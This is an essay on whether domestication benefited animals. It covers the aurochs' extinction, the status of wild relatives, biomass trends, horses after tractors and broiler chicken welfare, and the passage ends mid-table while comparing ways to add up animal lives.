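In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, Lord and colleagues proposed a definition of domestication that depends only on whether a population has evolved to need a human-made environment, regardless of who started the process. They place populations on a scale by how much human disturbance they tolerate or need. Wolves in the far north of Canada are at one end because they thrive where people are absent. Red foxes are further along because they do well near people but could manage without them. A population counts as domestic only if deaths outnumber births wherever human surroundings are missing.

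An animal can depend on people in this sense without having an owner. Between 76 and 83 percent of dogs live outside direct human control, and many of them still need the places where people live. Researchers ran cameras for 4,000 nights in a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms and photographed cats only at farms still in use.

Animals can also become dependent on people without having done anything to cause it. Western honey bees nest both in hollow trees and in buildings. Lord and colleagues write that if people destroyed the bees' natural habitat and the bees could use no other, they would come to need human surroundings and so would count as domestic. A population can become domestic because people have removed its alternative, and it would be strange to call that a bargain. Dependence can also end. Dingoes descend from domestic dogs that evolved to live without people in Australia,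 although no individual dog could have made that change.

The junglefowl that first came to the rice fields could go back to the forest, but intensive breeding can make animals more dependent on people. Broiler chickens, which farmers raise for meat, reproduce poorly unless someone carefully manages their feed. Lord and colleagues say that populations like this, which can't sustain themselves even in human surroundings, have no independent place on the scale.

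Lord and colleagues also don't adopt Rindos's definition of domestication as mutualism, because a net gain in fitness is hard to prove even for humans. Archaeology often can't settle the matter, because evidence that people used an organism doesn't show that both benefited. Body lice and probably bed bugs are domestic under their new definition, although people would be better off without them.

It is also unclear how far people have evolved in response to their animals. Adults' ability to digest milk, Pollan's example, may be a response to keeping cattle and camels. But researchers also linked extra copies of a gene for digesting starch to farming, and later work dates selection for them to hundreds of thousands of years before the first farms.

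### What is left of "partner"

Most of the human changes we can be certain of were in behaviour. Zeder has stressed that people adapt to the relationship by learning and teaching others, while animals adapt by breeding, over generations. A herder who finds that the herd needs fewer bulls can cull the extra ones that autumn and tell the neighbours. A cow can also learn, for instance which gate leads to food, but cattle have no comparable way to change how herders behave.

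People can also replace one herded species with another, but the animals cannot choose other herders. Larson and Fuller report evidence that people in Libya penned and herded Barbary sheep, a local wild species, and abandoned them after sheep and goats arrived from western Eurasia some 8,000 to 7,500 years ago.

Biologists call any species in a close relationship with another a "partner", even a bed bug, but in ordinary speech the word suggests someone who can ask for different terms. Junglefowl could do something a little like that, since they could stay in the trees if villagers killed too many of them. Their descendants lost this option as they came to depend on people, who kept learning new ways to manage them. The everyday sense of "partner" therefore fits the start of the chicken's history much better than a modern farm, and it never fitted cattle well.

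Some scholars would avoid the problem by changing the verb. *Unravelling domestication* describes a proposal to write that mice evolved domestication traits, rather than that ancient people domesticated them. This is an improvement for mice, because people did not set out to keep them. The same wording would be true of cattle, but it would omit the fact that people were killing the young bulls.

*The Ethics of Farm Animal Biotechnology from an Anthropological Perspective* (2021) defends the view that domestication was a partnership against the historian Yuval Harari, who treats it as the beginning of a long history of cruelty. The article argues that archaeology and genetics show a mutualism that developed gradually, with "clear benefits for both parties". In its account, early management helped both people and animals survive, and people came to care for and protect their animals within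 the environments they built for themselves. The article also cites research that found affection for the animals even among industrial pig farmers.

The asymmetry Zeder describes can support this defence. Because people learn quickly, they can improve an animal's life much faster than natural selection could. The article's examples include gene editing to produce hornless cattle, which don't need painful dehorning, and pigs resistant to a disease that causes great suffering. But, as the article acknowledges, people can also leave one species for another and manipulate animals' lives to increase their own benefit, so whether the animals gain from human learning depends on what people want from them.

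The article is right, contrary to Harari, that domestication did not begin as one species' assault on all the others. Junglefowl came for grain, and the hen at Weston Down lived long enough for her leg to mend. But the article's claim of clear mutual benefit goes beyond the evidence, since Lord and colleagues find it hard to demonstrate mutualism at all. Signs of care also don't show how well the animals lived, because anyone who depends on a herd has to keep it alive.

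## What happened to the wild relatives, from the aurochs to the present

Even if cattle never chose to live with people, they may have had no better option. We can test the claim that they would otherwise have declined or gone extinct by looking at what happened to the animals that stayed wild. The aurochs appears to be the strongest evidence for this claim.

### The last herd

The aurochs disappeared region by region over some eight thousand years. It vanished from the Danish islands between 8,000 and 7,500 years ago, after the rising sea had cut them off and well before anyone farmed there. It was gone from Britain and northern China by roughly 3,000 years ago. In Central Europe it died out as people cleared large tracts of forest between the ninth and twelfth centuries, and from the thirteenth century it survived only in eastern Europe. Nobody knows when it died out in India, because its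 bones are hard to tell from those of zebu.

Aurochs lasted longest in Poland. The princes of Mazovia, and later the Polish kings, reserved the right to hunt them, refusing it to even the greatest nobles, and hunted them sparingly. According to *The Ancient Aurochs* (Słomski, 2011), King Sigismund I had the last herd fed and cared for all year. It lived in the forest of Jaktorów, near Warsaw, where royal inspectors counted the animals from time to time.

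Breedingback's *The horn of the last aurochs bull* (2017) gives counts of 38 aurochs in 1564, 24 in 1599 and four (three bulls and a cow) in 1602. The last bull was dead by 1620, and inspectors noted in 1630 that the last cow had died three years earlier, apparently of natural causes.

Between 1564 and 1599 the herd shrank by a little over 1 percent a year, which would fit a slow loss of good pasture. Twenty of the remaining 24 animals then disappeared within three years. Pasture rarely disappears that fast, so disease, poaching or a terrible winter seems more likely. The inspectors of 1602 may also have missed some animals. With one cow left, the herd could produce at most about one calf a year.

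The cow that died in 1627 may not have been the last aurochs. Archaeologists in Sofia found an aurochs horn core in a layer from the late seventeenth or early eighteenth century. But horns last a long time and people kept them as trophies, so this one could be older than the layer.

### What killed the aurochs

People had hunted aurochs since long before farming, and hunting probably caused much of their decline across most of their range. It explains less of the decline at Jaktorów, where only the king could hunt. Habitat loss mattered more there, and perhaps in Europe generally. Aurochs seem to have favoured river valleys, wet woodland and low, flat ground, which also made good hay meadows and fields.

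Cattle made it even harder for aurochs to survive because the two ate much the same food. As forest spread over Europe after the Ice Age, aurochs had to live in the remaining open country and along the forest edge, and herders later brought their cattle to the same places. Herders could also feed their cattle hay in a hard winter, so the cattle survived to compete with aurochs again in spring.

Cattle may also have passed diseases to the aurochs at Jaktorów. Nobody diagnosed those animals, but the guess is reasonable because rinderpest, a cattle plague that reached East Africa with livestock in the late 1880s, killed enormous numbers of wild buffalo there.

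Interbreeding is the hardest cause of the decline to assess. A wild bull that mated with a farmer's cow did the wild herd almost no harm, since he could also mate with wild cows. A domestic bull that mated with a wild cow did more harm, because he used up one of her few pregnancies and brought domestic genes into the herd. If villagers caught the calf, the wild herd lost it. In India, interbreeding with zebu and the spread of herding probably both contributed to the extinction of the aurochs.

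Farmers and their cattle contributed to almost everything that killed off the aurochs except the older kind of hunting, so its extinction is poor evidence that cattle had to be domesticated to survive.

### Is the aurochs gone if its genes survive?

A defender of the bargain might reply that the aurochs never really died out, because cattle carry its genes. Rossi, Sinding and colleagues analysed 38 ancient genomes in *The genomic natural history of the aurochs* and found four distinct aurochs populations, in Europe, Southwest Asia, North Asia and South Asia. Domestic herds picked up genes from local aurochs as they spread. For instance, British and Irish breeds share some genetic variants with an aurochs that lived in England 6,750 years ago.

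The aurochs at Jaktorów belonged to the European population, which descended mainly from animals that had survived the coldest part of the Ice Age in Spain and Portugal. The founders of Europe's cattle came from the Near East, and farmers brought cattle with them when they arrived in Europe. The cattle that flourished and the aurochs that died out in Poland therefore came from different wild populations, rather than from one population that split when some of its animals were domesticated.

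A herd can preserve much of the European aurochs genome even if each animal carries only a small part of it. Suppose every cow carried its own random 5 percent. Twenty cows would hold about 64 percent of the genome between them (1 − 0.95^20), and sixty cows about 95 percent. Real cattle would preserve less, because they inherited many of the same pieces from the same few matings, and breeders removed some of what they inherited. Any part of the genome that never passed into domestic herds was lost when the aurochs went extinct.

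Sixty cows that carried a complete set of aurochs genes between them would still not be aurochs. They would lack the long legs and massive forequarters that the genes produced in combination, and they would have no wild herd to teach them where to find food in winter. In the 1920s Heinz Heck, at the Hellabrunn Zoo in Munich, tried to recreate the aurochs by crossing several breeds to get cattle that looked like it, but breeding for looks doesn't bring back the lost genes. Conservationists released some of the resulting Heck cattle in the Oostvaardersplassen, a Dutch nature reserve, in the 1980s and left them largely alone. Large numbers starved in the cold winters of 2005 and 2010, and the policy of leaving them alone ended in 2018. The reserve was an unfair test of the cattle because it was fenced, whereas an aurochs could have walked away to look for food.

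Aurochs DNA survives in domestic cattle such as Herefords, so the aurochs is partly alive and doing well if evolutionary success is measured by copies of genes. Conservationists can also be right to mourn it, because by 1627 no population was left that found its own food, chose its own mates and evolved without a keeper.

### Nine wild relatives

The other wild relatives have fared very differently from one another. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) grades species on its Red List from Least Concern to Extinct, with several levels of threat in between, including Endangered and Critically Endangered.

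| Wild relative | Domestic animal | IUCN status | Main causes of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurochs | Cattle | Extinct | Hunting; loss of land to farming and cattle |
| Wild horse (Przewalski's) | Horse | Endangered | Hunting; competition with livestock; hard winters |
| Wild dromedary | Dromedary | Not assessed; no wild population for about 2,000 years | Uncertain; probably hunting |
| Wild Bactrian camel | Bactrian camel | Critically Endangered (2008 assessment) | Hunting; loss of water and pasture; interbreeding |
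| African wild ass | Donkey | Critically Endangered | Hunting; competition with livestock for water and grazing |
| Wild water buffalo | Water buffalo | Endangered | Interbreeding with domestic buffalo; hunting; lost habitat |
| Wild boar | Pig | Least Concern | No general decline; hunting wiped it out in some countries |
| Red junglefowl | Chicken | Least Concern | Local hunting and forest loss; interbreeding with chickens |
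| Wolf | Dog | Least Concern | Past killing, largely to protect livestock |

Some of these animals are not the ancestors of their domestic counterparts. Przewalski's horse belongs to a different branch from the modern domestic horse, and the wild Bactrian camel split from the line of domestic camels hundreds of thousands of years before anyone kept camels. The wild ancestors of domestic horses and camels are extinct, so the table understates the loss for both.

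The wild boar, the ancestor of the domestic pig, is the clearest counterexample to the claim that animals could survive only by becoming domestic. Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight* (2025) estimates that there are about 20 million wild boar, with a combined weight of 1.7 million tonnes. That is roughly a twentieth of the combined weight of farmed pigs, but among wild land mammals, only the white-tailed deer has a larger total weight.

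Red junglefowl are also still widespread in southern Asia, but the wild form faces a less visible threat from introgression, in which genes from domestic chickens enter the wild population through interbreeding. In 2023 Meng Yue Wu and colleagues compared the genomes of living junglefowl with those of birds collected about a century earlier. They found that domestic ancestry makes up roughly 20 to 50 percent of the genome in modern wild populations. Junglefowl can therefore remain numerous while becoming less like the birds that first came to the rice fields. Red List assessments rely mostly on headcounts, which would not detect this change.

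The six extinct or threatened animals in the table are all large plant-eaters that usually bear one young at a time and need the same pasture or water as livestock. The other three, the wild boar, the junglefowl and the wolf, breed faster and eat different food. Nine animals are too few to show whether slow breeding or competition with livestock did more harm. Deer numbers suggest that large size and slow breeding are not enough to endanger an animal. Our World in Data lists 1.35 million moose and 2.4 million red deer, which are both large and slow to breed, and almost none of the moose depend on a keeper.

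Przewalski's horse needed human help to survive. By the end of the 1960s nobody could find one in the wild, and the whole living population descends from about a dozen wild-caught animals that bred in captivity. From the 1990s, conservationists returned some of the captive-bred horses to Mongolia. Captive breeding for release leaves a population as wild as its managers can make it, so the horse could be saved without being domesticated, at least once people cared enough to do it.

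### Why owned herds grew and wild herds shrank

People valued meat from both aurochs and domestic cattle, so demand alone does not explain why the cattle population grew while the aurochs died out. In *Property rights and domestication*, the economists Lueck and Torrens (2020) start from ownership, describing domestication as the conversion of wild populations into private property. Herders had a reason to spare a pregnant cow because they would own her calf, but hunters had less reason to spare a pregnant aurochs that someone else might kill.

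In their example, a single group controls a territory that can support 25,000 wild cattle. The herd grows by up to 20 percent a year when it is small, and more slowly as it nears the limit. If hunting costs nothing, the group does best by keeping 12,500 animals and killing 1,250 a year, which it can do indefinitely. The herd is wild but quite safe, because the group keeps other hunters out and has strong reason to plan ahead.

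Lueck and Torrens do not work out what happens when anyone may hunt, but it follows easily from their equations. Let *K* be the 25,000 animals the land can support, and let the cost of killing any given share of the herd equal the value of the same share of *c* animals. A group with exclusive rights profits most from a herd of (*K* + *c*)/2. With open hunting, newcomers keep arriving until the herd falls to *c* animals, when the catch is worth only what it costs.

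If *c* is 2,000, the group with exclusive rights keeps 13,500 cattle, while open hunting leaves 2,000. Open hunting also yields less meat, about 370 animals a year against 1,240. If better weapons cut *c* to 500, the protected herd falls only to 12,750, but the open one falls to 500, where one bad winter could wipe it out. Easier hunting is therefore far more dangerous to animals that nobody controls than to a protected herd.

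Once people can keep cattle in pens, even a group with exclusive rights has less reason to protect the wild ones. Lueck and Torrens assume that a group can take as many animals from a confined part of the herd as it once took from the whole wild population. In one example, 200 confined animals yield the 50 a year that previously required 1,000 wild ones. They don't consider what happens to the 800 animals left outside, but the group no longer depends on them for meat, and each one eats grass that could feed an owned animal.

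Jaktorów fits this account fairly well. The king's exclusive hunting right kept aurochs alive in Poland for centuries after Hungary had lost them. But it protected them only from hunters, and they still needed pasture that local people wanted for their own livestock. Unlike a herder, the king had no income at stake, so their survival depended on royal interest and on officials who carried out his orders.

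Wild animals can also recover without private ownership. White-tailed deer in the United States fell to perhaps half a million around 1900, then recovered to tens of millions after states restricted hunting. The loss of wolves, which eat deer, also helped. Wild populations need an owner, a village or a government that can limit the killing and keep some land open.

### Did domestication save these lineages or destroy their wild branches?

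The best argument that domestication saved some lineages is that hunters had exterminated many large animals before people kept herds. North America lost its horses at the end of the Ice Age, before anyone had domesticated horses. Our World in Data roughly estimates that the total weight of wild land mammals fell from about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago to 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago. The aurochs might have died out even if people had never domesticated cattle.

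The dromedary is probably the best example of an animal that might have died out without domestication. Its wild form seems to have been scarce already when people in Arabia domesticated it some 3,000 years ago, and it disappeared within about a thousand years. Dromedaries now number in the tens of millions. Some live wild in Australia, descended from pack animals that settlers brought there and later released.

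The argument is much weaker for cattle. Aurochs had lived alongside skilled hunters in Europe and Asia for tens of thousands of years. Herds and crops later fed a far larger population of farmers, who cleared the forests.

In a hypothetical case, wild cattle live in two valleys, and people domesticate only those in the first. The people's descendants later spread into the second valley with their herds, take the pasture and shoot the wild bulls. In hindsight, domestication seems to have been safer for the cattle than staying wild. But staying wild was dangerous in the second valley only because people had domesticated the cattle in the first. If they had domesticated neither herd, both might have survived. This seems close to what happened in Europe, and it means that domestication can benefit one branch of a lineage because it does so much harm to the others.

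Among the nine animals in the table, the claim that the alternative to domestication was extinction is plausible for the dromedary and perhaps the horse. It is wrong for the pig, the chicken and the dog. For cattle, donkeys and water buffalo, it holds, if at all, mainly in a world where people already had livestock.

### Mammals by weight since 1850

The bargain thesis often relies on a larger contrast between all the animals that live with people and all those that don't. The best recent figures for biomass, the total weight of living animals, come from *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), a study led by Lior Greenspoon of the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel. In the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and domestic mammals together. Humans and domestic mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes.

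Published figures for the decline of wild mammals are compatible but differ in precision. The study's abstract says that their total weight fell by more than half, which puts it below 100 million tonnes today. *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (Weizmann Institute of Science, 2025) gives a fall of about 70 percent, to 60 million tonnes. The looser wording may be wiser, because so little is known about wild animals in 1850.

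Most of the loss took place at sea. The institute estimates that marine mammals weighed 130 million tonnes in 1850 and weigh 40 million today, a fall that accounts for about 90 of the 140 million tonnes lost. The main cause was whaling. Whales do not compete with cattle for grass, and they could not have escaped hunting by living alongside people, so much of the shift from wild to domestic has nothing to do with which species joined people. Whales have recovered a little since the whaling moratorium of 1986.

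Our World in Data puts the total weight of wild land mammals in 1850 at about 50 million tonnes. Roughly 20 million tonnes remain, about as much as all the world's dogs weigh. Elephants account for a large part of the fall. According to the institute, African elephants alone weighed about as much in 1850 as all wild land mammals do now. African savanna elephants, the more numerous of the two living African species, are down to 1.3 million tonnes.

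The increase in humans and domestic mammals is many times larger than the loss of wild land mammals, so livestock did not simply replace wild animals. Farmers achieved this increase with synthetic fertilizer, fossil fuels, cleared land and more productive crops, mostly after 1850. Today's huge numbers of domestic animals are largely a product of modern farming, so they are weak evidence about what animals stood to gain from domestication ten thousand years ago.

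Poultry probably outweigh wild birds too, but by an uncertain margin. Two methods of estimating the weight of wild birds give 5 million and 24 million tonnes, compared with about 30 million for poultry. Wild birds could therefore make up 14 to 44 percent of the combined weight.

### How far to trust the old figures

Records of wild mammals in 1850 are sparse. Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) reports that the researchers assumed a land species' total weight had not changed since 1850 if they found no historical records for it. Many of those species have probably declined, so the true loss on land may be larger than the estimate.

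Estimates for the Ice Age differ even more. Manzano, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, argue that researchers have badly underestimated how many large plant-eaters the Earth once supported. A widely used estimate for the end of the Ice Age is about 200 million tonnes. Manzano and colleagues collected figures from grasslands and open woods around the world and found that many support around 10 tonnes of plant-eaters per square kilometre. They applied this to 62 million square kilometres of suitable land and added 1 tonne per square kilometre for another 71 million, for a total of about 700 million tonnes. A separate estimate based on methane trapped in ancient ice is about 800 million.

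If they are right, livestock today weigh about as much in total as wild plant-eaters did before people reduced their numbers, and the wild losses are several times worse than the usual figures suggest. Neither result supports the argument that wild animals were bound to do badly.

One weakness of this method, though, is that biologists mostly study animals where they are plentiful, so local densities are a poor guide to the whole range. This came up when Luca Santini and colleagues criticized the Weizmann team's estimate for today's wild mammals and proposed multiplying local densities by the size of each species' range. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Reply to Santini et al* that this gives 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, when their own total for all wild land mammals is about 20 million. It would also mean that eastern grey kangaroos outnumber people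 in Australia by 20 to 1.

Manzano and colleagues also apply densities from particular places to vast areas, and many of their examples are African reserves famous for their herds, so their total may be too high. But they cite bison on the North American prairie and Spain's livestock in 1750, both at more than 10 tonnes per square kilometre over large areas, so the old estimate of 200 million tonnes could well be too low.

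### The forecast of 1996

Coppinger and three colleagues later tried to predict where the domestic alliance would lead. In *Global Population Growth and the Demise of Nature* (Warner, Feinstein and colleagues, 1996), they wrote that people and their domestic plants and animals made up over 20 percent of terrestrial biomass. They expected the share to reach 60 percent by the middle of the twenty-first century. They took the figures from a 1981 estimate by Arthur Westing, which also projected that the share would reach 40 percent within thirty years.

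Today's figures for land mammals confirm the direction of the forecast but cannot test its numbers, because the forecast was for a share of all terrestrial biomass. Humans and livestock now account for 98 percent of land mammals by weight, and had already reached about 80 percent by 1850. If terrestrial biomass includes plants, most of it is the wood of forest trees, and even the forecast's starting figure of 20 percent looks much too high.

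Warner and colleagues' explanation for the decline of wildlife is stronger than their percentages. They argued that members of the alliance feed one another and get protection from predators, while other large animals must search for food every day and risk being eaten. The alliance therefore outcompetes the rest of nature, and wildlife declines as the alliance grows. Warner and colleagues regretted this but thought it probably irreversible, and urged environmentalists to discuss how to manage whatever wildlife would remain at the margins.

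The claim that the decline is irreversible is less convincing. Warner and colleagues doubted that people would limit their own numbers, but world population growth has slowed from the 1.7 percent a year they cited to below 1 percent. Wolves have returned to parts of Europe where farmers had wiped them out. Deer and wild boar have multiplied in some of the most densely populated countries.

### Horses after the tractor

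Domestication has not guaranteed growing numbers either. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, long after railways and steam engines had taken over much of their work. By 1924, as cars, lorries and tractors spread, there were fewer than two million. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million in 1960.

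The number of American horses fell by roughly 5 percent a year for forty years. A herd of animals that live about twenty years would shrink at about that rate if its owners stopped breeding replacements, although many American horses went to slaughter before they grew old. Clark explains that horses could always have been kept in work at some wage, but that wage had fallen below the cost of their feed. Neither disease nor a shortage of grass caused the decline.

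Ownership had protected horses for as long as their work was worth the cost of keeping them. Domestic populations can shrink once owners have no reason to feed them, just as wild populations can when nobody has a reason to spare them. Domestic horses were in some ways more vulnerable than wild animals, because a fall in the price of tractors could reduce their numbers but not those of wild boar.

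People found other uses for horses, mainly riding and racing, and the United States again has several million. Heavy breeds that farmers had developed for ploughing had fewer other uses. The Suffolk Punch, once common on farms in eastern England, is down to a few hundred animals in Britain.

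## Whether large numbers make a good deal for the animals

The number of horses on American farms fell sharply after tractors arrived, but the average horse probably came to live better, since carrying a rider at weekends is easier than pulling a plough. Chickens have become more numerous, while their lives have probably got worse. People now kill about nine chickens a year for every person alive, according to Our World in Data (2025), and most of those birds spend their few weeks of life in crowded sheds.

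### Harari's calf and rhinoceros

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari made the best-known recent case against the bargain in *Sapiens*, a history of humankind published in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014. In a passage quoted in LitCharts' *Yuval Noah Harari Character Analysis*, he allows that domestic chickens and cattle may be an evolutionary success but calls them "among the most miserable creatures that ever lived". In another, quoted on Quotewise, he compares a calf fattened in a tiny box with a wild rhinoceros whose species is nearly extinct. He thinks the rhinoceros is probably more satisfied, and that being one of the last of its kind doesn't make it less so. By 2015 Harari was calling the treatment of animals on industrial farms perhaps the worst crime in history, a phrase Singer later quoted in The New York Review of Books.

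According to LitCharts' summary of *Sapiens*, Harari argues that a calf in a box suffers despite having milk, shelter and medicine because it is separated from its mother. A wild calf that lost its mother usually died, so calves inherited a strong urge to stay close to her. A dairy farmer who takes the calf away and feeds it keeps it alive but leaves that urge unmet. Harari supports this with the psychologist Harry Harlow's experiments on infant monkeys. Harlow raised them with metal dummies that dispensed milk. They had enough to eat, but they grew up disturbed and could not fit in with other monkeys.

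Some wild urges do not outlast domestication, though. Breeders have largely removed the urge to sit on eggs from commercial laying hens, because a hen that sits stops laying. They had no such reason to remove the calf's attachment to its mother. Researchers therefore have to check each urge separately. One way is to make the animal work for what it seems to want. Hens that are about to lay, for example, will push through a heavy door to reach a nest.

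Harari is less careful about lifespans. He says that farmers slaughter the vast majority of chickens and cattle when they are between a few weeks and a few months old. That is true of chickens raised for meat, but beef cattle usually live for at least a year and dairy cows for several years.

### How suffering can spread

Predators soon catch a junglefowl that can barely walk, so genes that cripple birds stay rare in the wild. On a chicken farm, neither lame nor healthy birds leave offspring, because the farmer slaughters them all before they mature. A breeding company chooses their parents, which live in separate flocks.

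*Genetic parameters for body weight and different definitions of residual feed intake* describes how one company, Cobb-Vantress, selects birds for breeding. Over 16 rounds of selection, it weighed 56,649 birds and tested how efficiently the heaviest 22,281 turned feed into weight. The birds came to mature so much earlier that the company began weighing them six days sooner.

Suffering affects this process only when it costs somebody money. Suppose that 97 of every 100 chicks of a healthy strain reach slaughter and earn the farmer 50 cents each, or $48.50 in all. In a heavier strain, many birds limp and only 95 reach slaughter, but each earns 60 cents, for a total of $57. Farmers will order the heavier strain, and its numbers will grow.

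Singer describes how Rembrandt, the third-largest American egg producer, kept millions of hens at 48 square inches each, about half a sheet of letter paper. When crowded like this, more hens died and each hen laid fewer eggs, but the company got more eggs from each expensive shed. Rembrandt has since begun moving its hens out of cages because customers were starting to object.

Farmers have some reason to care about leg health, since lame birds gain less weight and slaughterhouses reject more of their carcasses. Breeders profit from reducing lameness until further improvement would cost more than it saves. Many birds may still be in pain at that point.

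A population can also grow while its members live worse even when nobody keeps them. Rindos had already accepted that farming could spread while leaving farmers hungrier, and Harari told Michigan Public's *We Went From Hunter-Gatherers To Space Explorers, But Are We Happier?* (2015) that the average person's life probably got worse. Slow Boring's *The domestication of people and animals* gives another reason farming could spread. Hunter-gatherers rarely numbered more than one per square mile, while good farmland could feed over a thousand, so farmers could take their neighbours' land even if each farmer ate worse. Crowded chicken sheds displace free-range flocks for much the same reason.

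### The meat chicken

Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* reports that 87.9 billion land animals were slaughtered in 2024, and Sentient Media's *How many chickens are killed* estimates that about 75 billion chickens are killed for meat each year. Chickens raised for meat, called broilers, are therefore the typical farm animal by number, though not by weight.

For most of its history, the chicken was not much bigger than a junglefowl. Bennett, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere*, measured hundreds of leg bones from digs in London. Until about 1340, the bones were about as wide as a junglefowl's. They widened over the next three centuries, then changed little until 1900. The largest increase in size came after the Chicken of Tomorrow programme, a breeding drive in the United States in the 1940s and 1950s.

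Researchers have measured the effect of breeding by raising old and new broiler strains side by side. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* reports that at 56 days a 1957 strain weighed 0.90 kilograms and a 2005 strain weighed 4.20, or 4.7 times as much. The newer birds needed a third less feed for each gram they gained. Broilers took 10 to 12 weeks to reach market weight in the 1950s and 6 or 7 by the 1990s, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*. They now take 5 or 6 weeks.

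Broilers' legs often can't keep up with their growth. Inspectors watch a bird walk and give it a gait score from 0, for a normal walk, to 5, for a bird that cannot walk. A bird that scores 3 has an obvious defect that hampers its movement. *Automated pose estimation reveals walking characteristics associated with lameness in broilers* cites a British survey in which 27.6 percent of broilers scored 3 or worse and 3.3 percent could hardly walk. The share scoring 3 or worse varies widely between flocks. In *Top-view characterization of broiler walking ability and leg health using computer vision*, only 9 of 118 birds scored 3 or worse at 34 days. That sample is too small to show whether broilers' legs have improved since the survey.

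Experiments with painkillers suggest that lame birds are in pain and don't just walk awkwardly because of their build. *In pursuit of a better broiler* reports that lame birds chose feed that contained painkillers, and that other lame birds walked better after treatment. Better walking is not proof of pain on its own, because some painkillers also reduce swelling, but the birds' choice of feed is hard to explain unless they were in pain.

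The veterinary scientist John Webster estimates that about a third of broilers are in chronic pain for the last third of their lives. If so, broilers as a whole spend about a ninth of their lives in chronic pain (⅓ × ⅓). That is a terrible figure for billions of animals, but it does not by itself show that the average broiler's life is not worth living. That also depends on how severe the pain is and on what the rest of the bird's life is like in a crowded shed that reeks of ammonia.

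Breast muscle has also outgrown the heart and lungs. When the muscles need more oxygen than these organs can supply, the heart strains and may fail, and fluid collects in the abdomen, a condition called ascites. Bennett and colleagues cite a study in which delaying slaughter from five weeks of age to nine raised the death rate sevenfold. Most broilers are slaughtered before their bodies would fail, so a broiler rescued from slaughter may not have many good years ahead.

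The parents of broilers inherit the same appetite and rapid growth but have to live long enough to breed, and *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* notes that growth and reproduction work against each other. Farmers therefore give the parents much less feed than they would eat. Scientists disagree about how much these birds suffer. Some regard restriction as good for the birds' health, while others argue that birds bred for a huge appetite stay hungry on a ration that meets their nutritional needs. Wild animals are often hungry too, but hunger seldom helps them to breed. If the critics of restriction are right, hunger in broiler parents increases the number of their descendants, because a hen that ate her fill would lay fewer fertile eggs.

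### Hens, cattle and dogs

The cage is the main problem for many laying hens. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, filmed hens and found that a hen needs 87 square inches to stand, 204 to turn round and 297 to flap her wings. Singer wrote in 2016 that the American industry's guidelines allowed as little as 67 square inches per hen. The European Union banned the standard battery cage in 2012. A cage-free hen can walk and flap her wings, but her skeleton still has to supply calcium for some three hundred eggs a year, and broken breastbones are common in every kind of housing. Egg producers also kill about six billion male chicks a year because they lay no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat.

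Beef cattle on pasture are the defenders' best farm example. A calf typically stays with its mother for six months or more, grazes in a herd and can walk, lie down and groom freely. It may also be castrated without pain relief, endure cold winters and travel a long way to slaughter by truck. A life entirely on pasture is not the rule even for beef cattle, since many spend their last months in a crowded feedlot. Still, a life spent on pasture is plausibly worth living, and few critics of broiler sheds would say it is as bad as a broiler chicken's.

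Pet dogs do better still, often living for more than ten years, and many owners pay for surgery that no farmer would buy for a hen. According to LitCharts (2024), Harari also treats pets and racehorses as exceptions to the catastrophe that domestication brought to most domesticated animals. Pet owners usually want the dog itself to be happy, while farmers mainly want what their animals produce.

Even so, people can love dogs and still breed them in harmful ways. The French bulldog became the most popular breed in the United States in 2022. Its numbers rise because people find its flat face charming, but that face makes it hard for many of these dogs to breathe, even though no one is cruel to them in the ordinary sense.

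### Lives in the wild

Defenders of the bargain are right that wild lives are often short and hard. In a population that neither grows nor shrinks, each pair of parents leaves on average two offspring that survive to breed. If a junglefowl hen hatches twenty chicks in her life (an invented figure), on average eighteen die before breeding. A wild cow that bears eight calves loses six, and a fish that lays a million eggs loses nearly all of them.

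Harari writes that wild chickens and cattle had "a fair chance of living for a respectable number of years". By these figures, a wild calf has a one in four chance of growing up, and a wild chick has a one in ten chance. Singer's figures imply that fewer than 2 percent of American broilers die before slaughter at about six weeks, so a broiler chick is probably much more likely than a wild chick to live for six weeks. Wild adults also carry parasites, go hungry in bad seasons and die of infected wounds that a vet could treat.

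In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued from a mathematical model that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature, because so many more animals are born than can survive. In 2019 Ng and Zach Groff found an error in the model. The corrected version doesn't show whether suffering or enjoyment is greater.

Death rates alone can't settle the matter, because an early death may involve little suffering. A snake may kill a three-day-old chick within a minute, and most fish die as eggs or larvae, perhaps before they can feel anything, but a lame broiler may be in pain for two weeks. We would have to know how long each kind of suffering lasts, how intense it is, and what the animal enjoys in between to compare their lives.

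### What can be measured

TABLE, which publishes guides to debates about food, distinguishes three common views of what animal welfare means: being healthy, feeling good, or behaving as the animal's kind does in nature. These views can conflict. A free-range hen can scratch and bathe in dust, but she has more contact with droppings than a caged hen does, so she is more likely to pick up the parasites they carry.

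Scientists can count injuries, measure stress hormones and watch what animals choose. Marian Dawkins, a biologist at Oxford, proposes asking only whether a change would improve the animals' health and whether it would give them something they want. Researchers can use these questions to compare two kinds of housing without first agreeing on a theory of animal consciousness.

But none of these methods shows the point below which a life isn't worth living. A hen can show that she prefers a nest to bare wire, but no experiment can offer her a choice between her life and no life at all. It is also hard to compare species. Nobody knows how many days of a hen's frustration would equal one day of a cow's grief for her calf, or whether the question has an answer. This uncertainty matters especially when people try to add up the welfare of huge populations.

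### Three ways to add up lives

Suppose a wild population, A, has 1,000 animals, each with a lifetime welfare of +2. People could instead keep a million animals whose lives are either barely worth living (population B) or slightly worse than nothing (population C).

| Population | Animals | Welfare of each | Total | Average | Score with a critical level of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wild) | 1,000 | +2 | 2,000 | +2 | 1,950 |
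| B (kept) | 1,000,000 | +0.01 | 10,000 | +0.01 | −40,000 |
| C (kept) | 1,000,000 | −0.01 | −10,000 | −0.01 | −60,000 |

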